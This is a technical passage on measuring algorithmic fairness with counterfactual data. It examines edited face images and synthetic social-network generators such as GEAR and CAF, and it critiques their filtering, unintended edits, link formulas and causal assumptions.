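On SocialCounterfactuals, the gap in recall between men and women almost disappears, but the ratio of their error rates does not shrink. The model still misclassifies men about 6.8 times as often as women, though this figure is imprecise because the error rate for women is tiny. The gap is small because both recalls are above 99%, so they must differ by less than one point. The remaining question is why the task became so easy.

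Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that biases enter fully generated pictures through secondary features. Stable Diffusion may give men and women different clothes, poses or surroundings, and each difference is another cue to gender. Their own pictures keep the clothes and background of the original photograph, so the model being tested has fewer of these cues.

The filtering of SocialCounterfactuals is another explanation, and probably a major one. Howard and colleagues generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832. In the last step, they used a CLIP model to check whether each picture showed the intended attributes. They kept a set varying race and gender only if CLIP identified the gender correctly in all 12 pictures, and a set varying physical characteristics and gender only if it did so in all 10. This CLIP model therefore has 100% recall for both genders in the sets that were kept, and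 a gap of zero, however biased it was on the pictures it removed. Sirotkin and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on different data, but related models tend to find the same pictures difficult.

The two explanations predict different results on the rejected pictures. The last filter removed 5,099 of the 13,035 race-and-gender sets that reached it, some because CLIP misclassified the race. A large gap in the removed sets would mean that the filter hid it, while a small one would favor the explanation that the pictures contain extra clues.

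People found the pictures slightly harder to classify than CLIP did. When Howard and colleagues checked a sample of the filtered pictures, 96% of those meant to show women had the correct occupation, race and gender, whereas the CLIP model tested later identified 99.92% of women. Before filtering, the most common fault was that annotators could not tell the person's gender, usually because the person faced away from the viewer. CLIP may classify some of these pictures from the clothing or setting.

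Generated pictures are also less varied. Sirotkin and colleagues measured how similar pictures of the same gender were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between pictures of men was 0.43 in real photographs, 0.53 in repainted ones and 0.65 in SocialCounterfactuals. If a model can classify one picture in a group of near-copies, it can usually classify the others.

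The 14.43 measured on real photographs is not necessarily the correct answer, although Sirotkin and colleagues treat closeness to it as evidence of quality. Real photographs of men and women show different people in different places, and part of the 14.43 may come from those differences, which a counterfactual test should remove. The repainted pictures show the same scenes for both genders, so 4.97 could be nearer to the effect of the face alone. It could also be too low, if the editor paints unusually masculine men and feminine women. Without the ideal edit, the comparison cannot show which estimate is right.

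In a different test, Howard and colleagues gave six models a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and looked at the 12 pictures from their dataset that each model ranked highest. A balanced selection would include each combination of race and gender once. Their score, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest group's share to its fair share. Before any retraining, CLIP averaged 1.02 on a subset of occupations, or about 2.8 times the fair share, and ALIP averaged 1.40, or about four times.

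These scores exaggerate the bias, because 12 pictures chosen at random will rarely include exactly one from each group. Choosing at random from a large balanced pool would give an average MaxSkew of about 1.02, which is the same as CLIP's score and well below ALIP's. CLIP may also have benefited from being used as the filter, although another model, FLAVA, scored 0.98 without that advantage.

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with CLIP may introduce bias. In defence of the dataset, they report that training CLIP on it reduced MaxSkew on two collections of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 and from 0.323 to 0.283. This is a good reason to use the pictures for training, but a test set should include the difficult cases that the filter removed.

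### How much unintended changes can matter

Ramesh and colleagues built a second dataset without the specificity check, and its results give an idea of how much unintended changes can raise face recognition errors. The middle columns of the table below show the share of same-person pairs that Amazon's system failed to match when the edit added a thick beard.

| Group | With the check | Without the check | Highest rate expected without it |
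|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian men | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| East Asian women | 56% | 97% | 84% |
| Black men | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| Black women | 28% | 92% | 76% |
| White men | 3% | 28% | 61% |
| White women | 40% | 82% | 77% |
| Indian men | 4% | 9% | 44% |
| Indian women | 19% | 72% | 63% |

Without the check, a tester would conclude that the system almost always fails to recognise a Black woman after a beard is added to her face, but with the check it still recognises her in most cases. White women also have a higher error rate than Black women with the check and a lower one without it, so unintended changes can affect which group appears to be treated worst.

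Omitting the check made little difference for hair colour and almost none for skin tone, but it mattered more for sunglasses, where the error rate for Indian women rose from 3% to 25%, and for shoulder-length hair, where the rate for Black men rose from 5% to 32%.

The last column of the table suggests that the two datasets differ in more than whether this check was applied. About a third of the beard edits on Black women that had passed the earlier checks also passed this one. If the unchecked dataset contains the same mixture, a third of its pairs should have an error rate of about 28%. Even if the system failed on all the others, the overall error rate would be about 76%, but the measured rate was 92%. Five of the eight groups exceed the maximum calculated this way. Chance could explain some of the excess in samples of 75 pairs, but hardly all of it. The unchecked dataset may contain thicker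 beards or more heavily altered faces, so Ramesh and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the effect of the unintended changes that the check can detect.

CounterFace tests each attribute separately, so its results can also help rule out particular side effects. Amazon's system missed no matches in any group when the edit added or removed red lipstick or a smile. If a beard edit also adds a smile by accident, the smile is therefore unlikely to explain a missed match, unless the two changes together have an effect that neither has alone.

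### Preventing unintended changes

A mask keeps an edit out of the clothes and background, but it doesn't control what the editor generates inside the mask. Sirotkin and colleagues warn that their editor may add make-up to women and beards to men, following patterns in its training data. If a photograph shows several people, the editor gives them all the same gender.

A mask that limits the edit to skin can also leave out a cue the tester wanted to measure. Based on their training experiments, Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that CLIP associates gender mainly with clothing and context, and less with physical features. A model that relies on clothing will hardly respond when only the skin changes, so it may look fair.

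Oueslati and colleagues use a classifier to create the mask. At each step of the edit, they calculate which parts of the picture most affect the classifier's prediction for the target feature. The editor may redraw those parts, while the rest stays close to the original. This method needs no separate skin detector, but if the classifier uses make-up to recognise women, the mask will include the eyes and lips.

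For editors that move through a latent space, making the directions perpendicular removes some of the overlap between labelled attributes. Denton and colleagues addressed the overlap earlier, when they chose the faces for fitting each direction. Smiling correlates with several other attributes in CelebA, so a direction for make-up might also have added a smile, which would have invalidated their test of a smile detector. They therefore chose faces so that the share of smiles was the same with and without each attribute, and they balanced the label "Male" in the same way. Both methods work only for attributes that someone has labelled.

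If an editor takes text instructions, making them more detailed can help. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features to each request. With the editor FLUX.2-dev, the average race-change score, on a 1-to-5 scale, fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people, but by only 0.06 for white people.

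Those reductions average 0.87 points across the seven races, but FLUX's average score before the change was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62 before reaching the bottom of the scale. The reductions therefore cannot describe FLUX's typical edits, and probably come from a subset of pictures with larger changes. The method looks promising, but its average benefit must be smaller than these figures imply.

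### Matched grids and human ratings

Balakrishnan and colleagues assumed that some unintended changes would remain, and had people measure them. They moved each of 1,000 random faces to a neutral point in the latent space, on the boundaries between light and dark skin, short and longer hair, and male and female appearance. From there they moved in both directions for skin colour and gender, but only towards shorter hair, which produced a grid of eight matched faces.

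Five annotators rated every picture for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. The researchers then removed children, teenagers and unrealistic or ambiguous faces, which left 5,335 of the original 8,000 pictures. Many grids must have lost some of their eight faces, so the matching was no longer complete.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the pictures to re-examine a well-known result. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups in a set of parliamentarians' portraits. Balakrishnan's team trained two classifiers, one on CelebA and one on the more balanced FairFace dataset, and found the same pattern on their copy of the portraits.

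The apparent bias against dark-skinned women in the portraits did not appear on the generated grids. Among women with the same hair length, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference to the error rate. Short hair did raise the error rate for women. Hair length correlates with skin colour in the portraits, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men can look biased against dark-skinned women. A developer relying on the portraits might therefore add dark-skinned women to the training data, when the grid results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

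This does not overturn the finding about the commercial systems, which Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test. It also concerns only skin tone, one of the features people use to judge race. Their editor tended to add earrings to dark-skinned women, which could have hidden a real effect of skin tone. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have reduced errors on dark-skinned women in particular.

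An unintended change can cancel an effect as well as create one. Longer hair did not raise the error rate for men, although one might expect classifiers to mistake long-haired men for women. But longer hair sometimes came with a beard, which would have made those men easier to recognise as men, so the beards may have hidden an effect of hair length.

### Correcting for measured side effects

Once people have rated the side features, a regression can estimate how much each contributes. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 100 edits added lipstick. Compared with the null edits, the smile score rose by an average of 0.16 in those pictures and 0.06 in the other 40. A regression would attribute 0.06 to the change of sex and 0.10 to lipstick. Since lipstick was added in 60% of the edits, the average rise is 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12, which matches the original figure.

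Balakrishnan and colleagues write the general model as

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

where e is the classifier's error on a picture, each x is 1 if the picture has a certain feature and 0 if not, and ε is noise. Each β is the average change in error when that feature is added and the others stay the same. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, they used a logistic version of the model, in which the coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, about doubles the odds of an error.

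With 17 such variables, they found significant effects of facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age, and a negligible effect of skin colour. They name three conditions for interpreting the coefficients as causal effects.

The model's functional form must first be roughly right. An additive model assumes that lipstick has the same effect on every face. Balakrishnan and colleagues found exceptions to this kind of assumption in their data. The difference in error rates between men and women was fairly stable among younger and middle-aged adults, but not among children and older people.

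The regression must also include every relevant feature. Nobody had rated the earrings, so the model could not correct for them. The lipstick example has a similar weakness. If the editor adds lipstick mostly when it makes a face very feminine, the 0.10 includes part of the effect of sex, so the 0.06 is too low.

The regression must leave out anything that the attribute causes. If being female leads people to wear make-up, correcting for make-up removes part of the effect the tester wants to measure. The tester cannot determine from the ratings whether make-up belongs in the regression, because that depends on which features ought to change with sex.

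Even when all three conditions hold, mistakes in the ratings weaken the correction. Suppose the annotators overlook the lipstick in 20 of the 60 pictures that have it. The group without recorded lipstick then contains 40 pictures with an average rise of 0.06 and 20 with a rise of 0.16, so the regression attributes the group's average of 0.093 to sex instead of 0.06. If the editor had added lipstick to all 100 faces, no regression could separate the two effects, because there would be no faces without lipstick to compare.

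## Generating a social network whose counterfactual is known exactly

Nobody can make the ideal edit of a photograph, in which only the attribute differs. With a generated social network, a researcher can compute the equivalent, because the researcher wrote the equations for everyone's features, friendships and label (the outcome a model has to predict). The recipe has five steps:

1. Draw each person's sensitive attribute, hidden traits and feature noise. For each pair of people, also draw the noise that helps decide whether they are friends.
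2. Compute the features, the friendships and the labels.
3. Store every draw, along with any weights that the equations share.
4. Change the attribute of one person, or of many.
5. Recompute everything with the stored draws.

This is the calculation from the test-score example without its first step, because the noise is already on file.

Most of the file is link noise, with one value for each pair of people. A network of 2,000 people has 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, so at eight bytes per value the noise takes up only about 16 megabytes. Saving the random seed instead takes less space, but it works only if the program makes the same draws in the same order both times. If the program draws one extra number for each member of group 1, changing one person's group shifts every later draw to the wrong person.

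### The GEAR generator

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote a generator to test GEAR, their method for training fair graph neural networks. For each person i it works as follows:

- Attribute: S<sub>i</sub> is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.
- Traits: Z<sub>i</sub> is a list of 50 hidden traits, each from a standard normal distribution.
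- Features: X<sub>i</sub> = (25 of the traits) + S<sub>i</sub>v, where v is a list of 25 random numbers that is the same for everyone.
- Links: P(i and j are friends) = σ(cos(Z<sub>i</sub>, Z<sub>j</sub>) + 0.01 × [S<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>j</sub>]). The square bracket equals 1 if the two people belong to the same group and 0 if not.
- Label: Y<sub>i</sub> = 1 if w·Z<sub>i</sub> + 0.5 × (the average of S among i's neighbours) is above the mean for the network, where w is a list of random weights.

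Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability.

The attribute therefore affects features, friendships and labels, but with very different strengths. Its effect on features is large, because the vector v has a length of about 5 and so the two groups are about five standard deviations apart. A classifier could infer the attribute correctly for about 99% of people from the 25 features, even without the attribute's own column.

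Its effect on labels is tiny. If the weights in w are standard normal, w·Z<sub>i</sub> has a standard deviation of about 7, while the neighbours' average can add at most 0.5. Moving a person and all their neighbours from group 0 to group 1 would change the label of only about 3% of people, those who were just below the cut-off. If everyone moved from group 0 to group 1 and the program recalculated the mean, no label would change, because every score and the mean would rise by 0.5. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to store the original mean.

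If one person changes group, their bonus of 0.01 moves from members of the old group to members of the new one. But if everyone switches groups at once, no friendship changes, because every pair that shared a group still does.

### A link formula that gives too many links

The printed link formula cannot have produced the network that Ma and colleagues describe. With 50 independent traits, the similarity between two people averages zero and rarely goes beyond 0.3 in either direction, so the formula gives almost every pair a probability near one half. That makes about a million links, or 1,000 friends per person. The reported network has 4,120 links, about four friends each. (The listed average of 5.12 is one higher, probably because it counts each person as linked to themselves.)

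Some unreported step must have removed more than 99% of the links. The program might multiply every probability by about 0.004, or it might link only pairs whose score (the similarity plus any bonus) exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of about 0.40 would give the right total.

The reported counts fit the cut-off much better than multiplying the probabilities. Of the 4,120 links, 2,379 (57.7%) are within a group and 1,741 are between groups. Two people picked at random share a group 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Multiplying the probabilities would leave the within-group share at about 52%, because a bonus of 0.01 barely changes a probability near one half. But only about one pair in 500 exceeds the 0.40 cut-off, and the bonus raises that rate for same-group pairs by about 28%, which gives a within-group share of 58%.

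That is an inference from the totals, so anyone rebuilding the network should check the released code for the actual step, because it affects what they have to store. If the program uses probabilities, they need to save a random number for every pair, but if it uses a cut-off, the traits and attributes determine every friendship and there is no link noise to save.

The mismatch also appears in *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reprints the formula and reports 5,090 links among 2,000 people. Rerunning the generator with the original settings would typically change the total by only about 65, so the later paper probably used different ones. Scores from the two papers may not be comparable, even though both describe the same equations.

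### The CAF generator

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the second generator, which was made to test the paper's method, CAF. (Guo also led the survey that called for benchmark networks.) The generator divides a person's hidden traits into two kinds. The sensitive attribute shapes the "environment" traits, such as height if the attribute is gender. The "content" traits are associated with the label, as a person's finances might be with a credit rating.

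- Attribute and label: s<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are separate coin tosses, which come up 1 with probabilities p and q.
- Traits: each content trait is y<sub>i</sub> plus standard normal noise, and each environment trait is s<sub>i</sub> plus standard normal noise. The list z<sub>i</sub> contains both kinds.
- Features: x<sub>i</sub> = Wz<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>, where W is a table of random weights shared by everyone and b<sub>i</sub> is noise.
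- Links: i and j are friends if σ(cos(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) + ε<sub>ij</sub>) ≥ α, where ε<sub>ij</sub> is standard normal noise and α is a threshold.

Moving someone from group 1 to group 0 subtracts 1 from each of their environment traits. Their features and friendships may change, but their content traits and label stay the same. A model that always predicted the true label would therefore be counterfactually fair on this network. In GEAR's network, the true label can change with the neighbours' groups, so the same model would not be counterfactually fair, and some of the flips a tester counts as unfair would be correct predictions.

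A model can become biased here through the features, even though the attribute and the label are independent. The weights in W average 1, so each feature roughly resembles the sum of all the traits, and that sum is higher both for people with label 1 and for people in group 1. A classifier that relies on the sum will confuse group-1 people whose label is 0 with group-0 people whose label is 1.

The program also departs from its own causal model by drawing the label before the content, even though content determines the label in the model. Guo and colleagues defend this as a simplification, arguing that an optimal classifier would recover the same labels. But with four content traits and equally common labels, even the best classifier would get 16% of people wrong. The order makes no difference when the tester changes only the sensitive attribute.

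Researchers may have to rebuild this network themselves, because the instructions for the team's public code, *CAF-GNN*, list three real datasets as options but not the synthetic one.

### Two people and one friendship

A small example in the CAF form shows how a friendship can depend on one person's attribute. Each person has one content trait and one environment trait, listed in that order, and the link noise is zero. Person 1 is in group 1 and has traits (1.2, 1.3). The environment trait is the attribute, 1, plus stored noise of 0.3, so it would be 0.3 if Person 1 were in group 0. Person 2 is in group 0 with traits (0.9, −0.2), and does not change.

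The original similarity is

(1.2 × 0.9 + 1.3 × (−0.2)) / (1.77 × 0.92) = 0.82 / 1.63 = 0.50

where 1.77 and 0.92 are the lengths of the two lists.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Cosine similarity | Sigmoid | Friends at α = 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.2, 1.3) | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.62 | no |
| Counterfactual | (1.2, 0.3) | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.89 | 0.71 | yes |

The new friendship also changes a graph neural network's input about person 2, whose own traits have not changed. Flipping the attribute in the data table without updating the friendships would leave out this effect.

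Two people are friends when the sigmoid of their similarity plus the link noise is at least 0.65, which means the sum itself is at least 0.62. If the stored noise for this pair is 0.05, the sum is 0.55 in the original, where they are strangers, and 0.94 in the counterfactual, where they are friends. If the noise is 0.5, they are friends in both, and if it is −0.5, they are friends in neither. Changing the attribute changes whether they are friends only when the noise lies between −0.28 and 0.12, which happens 15% of the time.

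A program that drew new noise for the second run would produce very different results. The table shows the chance that the two people are friends in one run but not in the other.

| | Stored noise | New noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's attribute changes | 0% | 50% |
| Person 1 changes group | 15% | 51% |

With new noise, the friendship changes half the time even when everyone keeps their attribute, and changing the attribute adds only one percentage point. The second network would be a valid sample from the same generator, but not the counterfactual of the first. Almost all of any difference in a model's predictions between the two could come from reshuffled friendships. The first row is like a null edit of a photograph, and a generator of exact counterfactuals should score zero on it.

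### Settings that control the bias

Generators let a researcher choose how biased the network is. In GEAR's generator, the size of v controls the sensitive attribute's effect on features, the bonus of 0.01 controls its effect on friendships, and the weight of 0.5 controls its effect on labels.

The CAF settings are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues write that the probabilities p and q, the numbers of traits, features and people, and the threshold α control the biased generation process, but none of these connects the attribute to the label. Raising the threshold to get a realistic number of friendships also makes the network more segregated. When there are many traits, two members of group 1 with label 0 have a similarity of about 0.33, while a mixed pair with label 0 has a similarity of about zero. At α = 0.65, their chances of being friends are 39% and 27%. At α = 0.95, they are 0.45%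 and 0.16%, so the same-group pair is almost three times as likely to be friends.

By the same calculation, two members of group 0 with label 0 also have a similarity of about zero, because their traits are scattered around zero with no common direction. Among people with label 0, then, only members of group 1 prefer their own group, whereas in real social networks members of both groups usually do.

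Some recent test networks isolate one kind of bias at a time. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds three families of these networks, each with seven levels of bias, and measures only group fairness on them.

| Network | Setting | Range | Kept unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrBias | μ, where two features average −μ in one group and μ in the other | 1 to 7 | friendships, which are random |
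| StruBias | chance of a link within a community | 0.05 to 0.35 | features |
| SynFair | share of people with attribute 0 and label 0, equal to the share with 1 and 1 | 0.25 down to 0.07 | – |

SynFair's range is wide. The attribute and the label are unrelated at 0.25, while at 0.07 the label is 1 for 86% of group 0 and 14% of group 1.

Raising the other two settings changes the data less than their ranges suggest. In AttrBias, a classifier could guess the attribute correctly for 92% of people at μ = 1 and for 99.8% at μ = 2. Higher values make the numbers bigger but add almost no information about who belongs to which group. In StruBias, the chance of a link between communities is 0.0001. If each community has 250 of the 1,000 people, which is one reading of Zhu and colleagues' description, over 99% of links are internal even at the lowest level. Raising the setting then gives people more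 friends (about 87 instead of 12) without isolating the communities much further. The communities also come from ranking people on features that do not depend on the attribute, so the description must be missing a step that ties communities to groups.

To compute a counterfactual in any of these networks, a researcher needs to know what the attribute affects, as well as the stored draws. SynFair specifies how often each combination of attribute and label occurs, but not whether changing the attribute changes the label. In the simulated network of *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the order of the draws settles this. The program draws each person's label first, then sets the attribute to 1 with probability 0.7 if the label is 1 and 0.3 otherwise. It computes nothing from the attribute, so changing someone's attribute would change nothing else about them, even though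 the groups can differ greatly in their labels, features and friends.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) uses one number from 0 to 1 to control both the link probabilities and how closely the labels and features follow the attribute. This is convenient, but if a model becomes less fair as the number rises, the tester cannot tell which change was responsible.

### What real networks have that these lack

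In the GEAR and CAF networks, a friendship depends only on the two people involved, whereas in real networks it also depends on who else they know. In real networks, two friends of the same person often know each other (clustering), a few people have far more friends than the rest (a skewed degree distribution), and people form dense communities such as schools and workplaces.

If GEAR's program does use a cut-off of 0.40, the equations give a network far from this, in which only about 4% of the pairs among a person's friends would be friends with each other. Most friend counts would be near four, about 30 of the 2,000 people would have no friends, and probably nobody would have more than 14. CAF's network should also have little clustering, because each pair gets its own noise, which is usually larger than the similarity it is added to.

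Both generators also simplify the causes. *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* criticises earlier methods for assuming oversimplified causal relationships, and adds hidden causes that affect both features and friendships. GEAR's generator already has such causes in its hidden traits. But friends don't influence each other's features in either generator, and each person's attribute is set by an independent coin toss, whereas in real life relatives usually share a race.

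More realistic generators exist. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, add people to a network one at a time. A newcomer chooses an existing person v with a probability proportional to

(number of v's friends) + (e<sup>β</sup> − 1) × [v is in the newcomer's group]

The first term produces a few very popular people, and β sets the homophily. At β = 1, sharing a group counts for as much as 1.7 extra friends, which is a large boost for someone with two friends but hardly matters for someone with 200. In the version for friendship networks, the newcomer first chooses one acquaintance this way, then picks mostly from that person's friends, which creates clusters. Marey and colleagues adjusted the settings to match networks of political blogs, Facebook friends and scientific co-authors.

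Marey and colleagues then generated 1,024 networks of each type, with different group sizes and levels of homophily, and tested programs that recommend new connections. The fairness of the recommendations depended on other features of the network's structure even when homophily stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt fairness results from networks without popular people or clusters, although they measured fairness between groups and generated no counterfactuals.

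Stored noise can be added to a generator of this kind, but changing one early member's group can then change friendships throughout the network. A newcomer may choose a different friend, which alters how popular both candidates are and so affects the choices of everyone who arrives later.

How far the changes spread depends on how the program uses its random numbers. If it stores one number per choice, it can use that number to pick a position in a list where each candidate's share of the space matches their probability. Increasing one candidate's share shifts the others along, so the same number may now land on someone else, and friendships between people with no connection to the change will break. A program that stored a separate number for each pair could avoid most of this while producing each possible network as often as the first program does. Like the two test-score equations, the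 two programs fit the same data but give different counterfactuals.

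## Fitting a generated network to real data

Researchers who want counterfactuals for a real network have to fit equations to its data, because the true equations are unknown. Ma and colleagues did this to test GEAR on two real datasets as well as on their synthetic network. The Bail dataset covers 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute. The Credit dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers, with age as the sensitive attribute.

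### Shifting features and redrawing links

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Shift each feature by the difference between the group averages: x<sub>i</sub>′ = x<sub>i</sub> + (average in the new group) − (average in the old group).
2. Fit a link model, P(i and j have a link) = σ(cos(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) + γ × [s<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>j</sub>]), where γ is the extra pull between members of the same group.
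3. Regenerate the links of the whole network from the shifted features and new attributes.

They do this for three versions of each network, in which nobody, a random half or everybody belongs to group 1.

Suppose defendants in group 0 have two prior arrests on average and those in group 1 have three. Someone in group 0 with four arrests would have five in group 1. This is the test-score calculation, x = s + u, with u = 4. But a person in group 1 with no arrests would have −1 in group 0, and a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 can become 0.8. A model's prediction may change only because its training data contained no such values.

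The shift also treats the whole difference between the averages as an effect of the sensitive attribute. The Bail dataset includes only defendants whom a court released. If judges demanded a cleaner record from one group, part of the difference would come from the judges' standards, but the shift would still count it as an effect of race on people's arrests.

Like the formula for GEAR's synthetic network, the printed link formula gives far too many links. Cosine similarity is never below −1, so any two people from different groups have at least a 27% chance of a link. That would produce about 24 million links between groups in Bail, where the real number is 149,049.

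Even if the link model fits well, regenerating the network with new random noise changes links that flipping someone's attribute should not affect. If the model gives two linked defendants a 10% chance of a link, their link will probably disappear even when nobody's attribute changes. Comparing the original network with a regenerated one therefore mostly measures these random changes.

The fair comparison is between two networks regenerated with the same stored noise, one with the actual attributes (a null edit) and one with the changed attributes. Ma and colleagues report the average share of predictions that change, but do not say whether the original network is one of the versions they compare.

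A tester who wants to keep the original network could instead infer the link noise. If the program creates a link whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the pair's probability, then a linked pair with a probability of 0.10 must have drawn a number below 0.10. If the flip lowers that probability to 0.08, the link has a 0.08/0.10, or 80%, chance of surviving. Pairs whose probability doesn't change stay linked or unlinked. The result still depends on the fitted probabilities being right.

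Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models could explain the same data. They tried others and found "generally consistent" results, but published only those from the model above. Agreement among the models would be weaker evidence if, in all of them, the attribute caused the difference in averages.

### Learning the generator

GEAR uses a different generator while it trains its own model. This one is a variational autoencoder that works on one person's surroundings at a time:

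1. Select the 20 people who matter most to the person's position in the network, including the person.
2. Encode each of them as a list of numbers, h.
3. Decode the features and links from the codes and the attributes.
4. To make a counterfactual, keep the codes, change the attribute of the central person or of some neighbours, and decode again.

The codes play the part of the noise. As in *Fader Networks*, training has to keep the attribute out of them, so it minimises a sum of three terms:

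E[−log p(X, A | H, S)] + KL[q(H | X, A) ‖ p(H)] + βL<sub>d</sub>

Here X stands for the features, A for the links, H for the codes and S for the attributes. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The third penalises codes from which another network, called a discriminator, can guess which of four ranges contains the share of the 20 people who belong to group 1. Hiding this range is easier than hiding every person's attribute, so the codes could still contain some information about individual attributes.

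A more basic difficulty is that the training data contain only one version of each neighbourhood. Training therefore checks the decoder's output only for the actual attributes, through the first term, and leaves its output for the changed attributes unchecked. Suppose, for example, that a decoder computes a customer's monthly purchases as 10 + 4h in group 0 and 14 + 4h in group 1. A customer in group 1 with 20 purchases has h = 1.5, so the counterfactual in group 0 is 10 + 4 × 1.5 = 16.

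We could instead reverse the sign of every code in group 1 and change the decoder's formula for that group to 14 − 4h. The same customer then has h = −1.5, and the decoder still reconstructs 20 purchases exactly. Because a standard normal distribution is symmetric, the codes have the same distribution as before, and all three training terms can be just as low. But the counterfactual is now 10 − 4 × 1.5 = 4. As with the two test-score equations, we cannot tell from the data which answer is correct.

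A researcher must make assumptions to choose between them. In *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, Liu, Chen and colleagues note that calculating counterfactual probabilities normally requires the underlying causal model. They use a result by Judea Pearl and Jin Tian that identifies one such probability from ordinary data if there is no hidden confounding and the effect never runs in opposite directions for different people. Even then, the probability describes a population and does not give a particular person's counterfactual.

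Theoretical guarantees for learned generators have the same limit. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, by a different team of Ma and colleagues, presents a method for tabular data that ensures counterfactual fairness if the generator has learned the counterfactual distribution "sufficiently well", a condition nobody can check on real data.

### Real credit records with known outcomes

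One way around this is to keep the real records and invent only the effect under test. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, made two networks of this kind from the Credit records. Their program works as follows:

- Attribute: a classifier estimates from a customer's real features O<sub>i</sub> how likely the customer is to belong to group 1, and the program draws s<sub>i</sub> with that probability.
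- Features: x<sub>i</sub> = O<sub>i</sub> + g(attributes of i and i's neighbours) + ξ<sub>i</sub>, where g is a graph neural network with random weights and ξ<sub>i</sub> is noise.
- Label: a second classifier computes y<sub>i</sub> from x<sub>i</sub>.

The program can then recompute the feature with everyone in group 1 and again with everyone in group 0. For example, a customer might have a real value of 3.0 and noise of 0.2. If g returns 1.0 when everyone is in group 1 and −0.5 when everyone is in group 0, the two versions of the customer's feature are 4.2 and 2.7.

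Dai and colleagues measure how much a model's rate of positive predictions differs between these two worlds. For an ordinary graph neural network, the true difference was 19.6 percentage points in one dataset and 68.8 in the other. The gaps in demographic parity were only 5.8 and 8.3 points, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed most of the effect. Dai and colleagues' estimator, which has to infer the effect from the network as it stands, gave 17.9 and 67.2 points.

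Known outcomes also let researchers detect estimator failures that would go unnoticed in real data. The method assumes that the noise in a person's features is unrelated to the structure of the network around them. When Dai and colleagues made the noise interact with the neighbours' influence, the average error rose from under 1 point to 11.4 points at the strongest setting.

However, the known outcome concerns only the invented part. If being a woman lowered someone's credit limit in real life, that effect is already in O<sub>i</sub> and stays there in both worlds. Only the output of g changes, and real social influence may look nothing like a random neural network. Dai and colleagues also hold the links fixed, so the attribute cannot affect who knows whom. Their score is a net change, so opposite flips cancel, although a researcher with the stored draws could calculate a flip rate instead.

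The construction also shows how GEAR's shift can go wrong. The real features influence the attribute, so the groups would differ on average even if g always returned zero. In that case, shifting by the difference in averages would imply an effect that the program doesn't contain.

### Using a similar real person

Guo and colleagues object that flipping or decoding can produce people who could not exist, and that no real counterfactuals are available to train the decoder. CAF therefore looks for counterfactuals among the real people in the network. For a woman with a low credit rating, it finds men with a similar background and the same rating. Formally, it searches for the person j that minimises

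‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖², subject to y<sub>j</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub> ≠ s<sub>i</sub>

where h is the model's learned description of a person and their surroundings. CAF takes the ten closest people, and where a label is missing it uses a model's guess.

A match is a real person with real neighbours, and finding one requires no theory of how the network arose, but the closest person is often not the counterfactual. Each description has a content half and an environment half, and the environment half is supposed to change with the attribute. Suppose a person in group 1 has a content trait of 1.0 and an environment trait of 1.3. Under the equations of CAF's synthetic network, the exact counterfactual has traits of 1.0 and 0.3, at a distance of 1.0. Someone in group 0 with traits of 1.4 and 1.0 is only 0.5 away. Even if the network contains someone with exactly the right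 traits, the search picks this second person, who has the wrong content and an unusually high environment trait for group 0.

Guo and colleagues checked CAF's matches on the synthetic network, where they could compute the true counterfactuals. The matches were closer to these than GEAR's decoded versions or versions with only the attribute flipped. This is good evidence that matching can help in training, but the synthetic network was built on the same split between content and environment that CAF assumes. The same check isn't possible on Bail or Credit.

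Matching has further limits for testing. A match has different noise from the original person, as in the earlier example of students matched by score. The match also has their own friends, so they cannot show how changing the original person's attribute would affect that person's friends. CAF also requires the match to have the same label as the original person, so it cannot represent an attribute that changes the outcome.

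Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* that some people have no good match. Their method rewires a network before training. When two members of the same group are linked, it replaces one of them with the most similar person from the other group. In one of the Pokec samples, this raised the average number of other-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13, out of about 16.5 neighbours. But 8,183 of the 66,569 users, about one in eight, still had no other-group neighbours.

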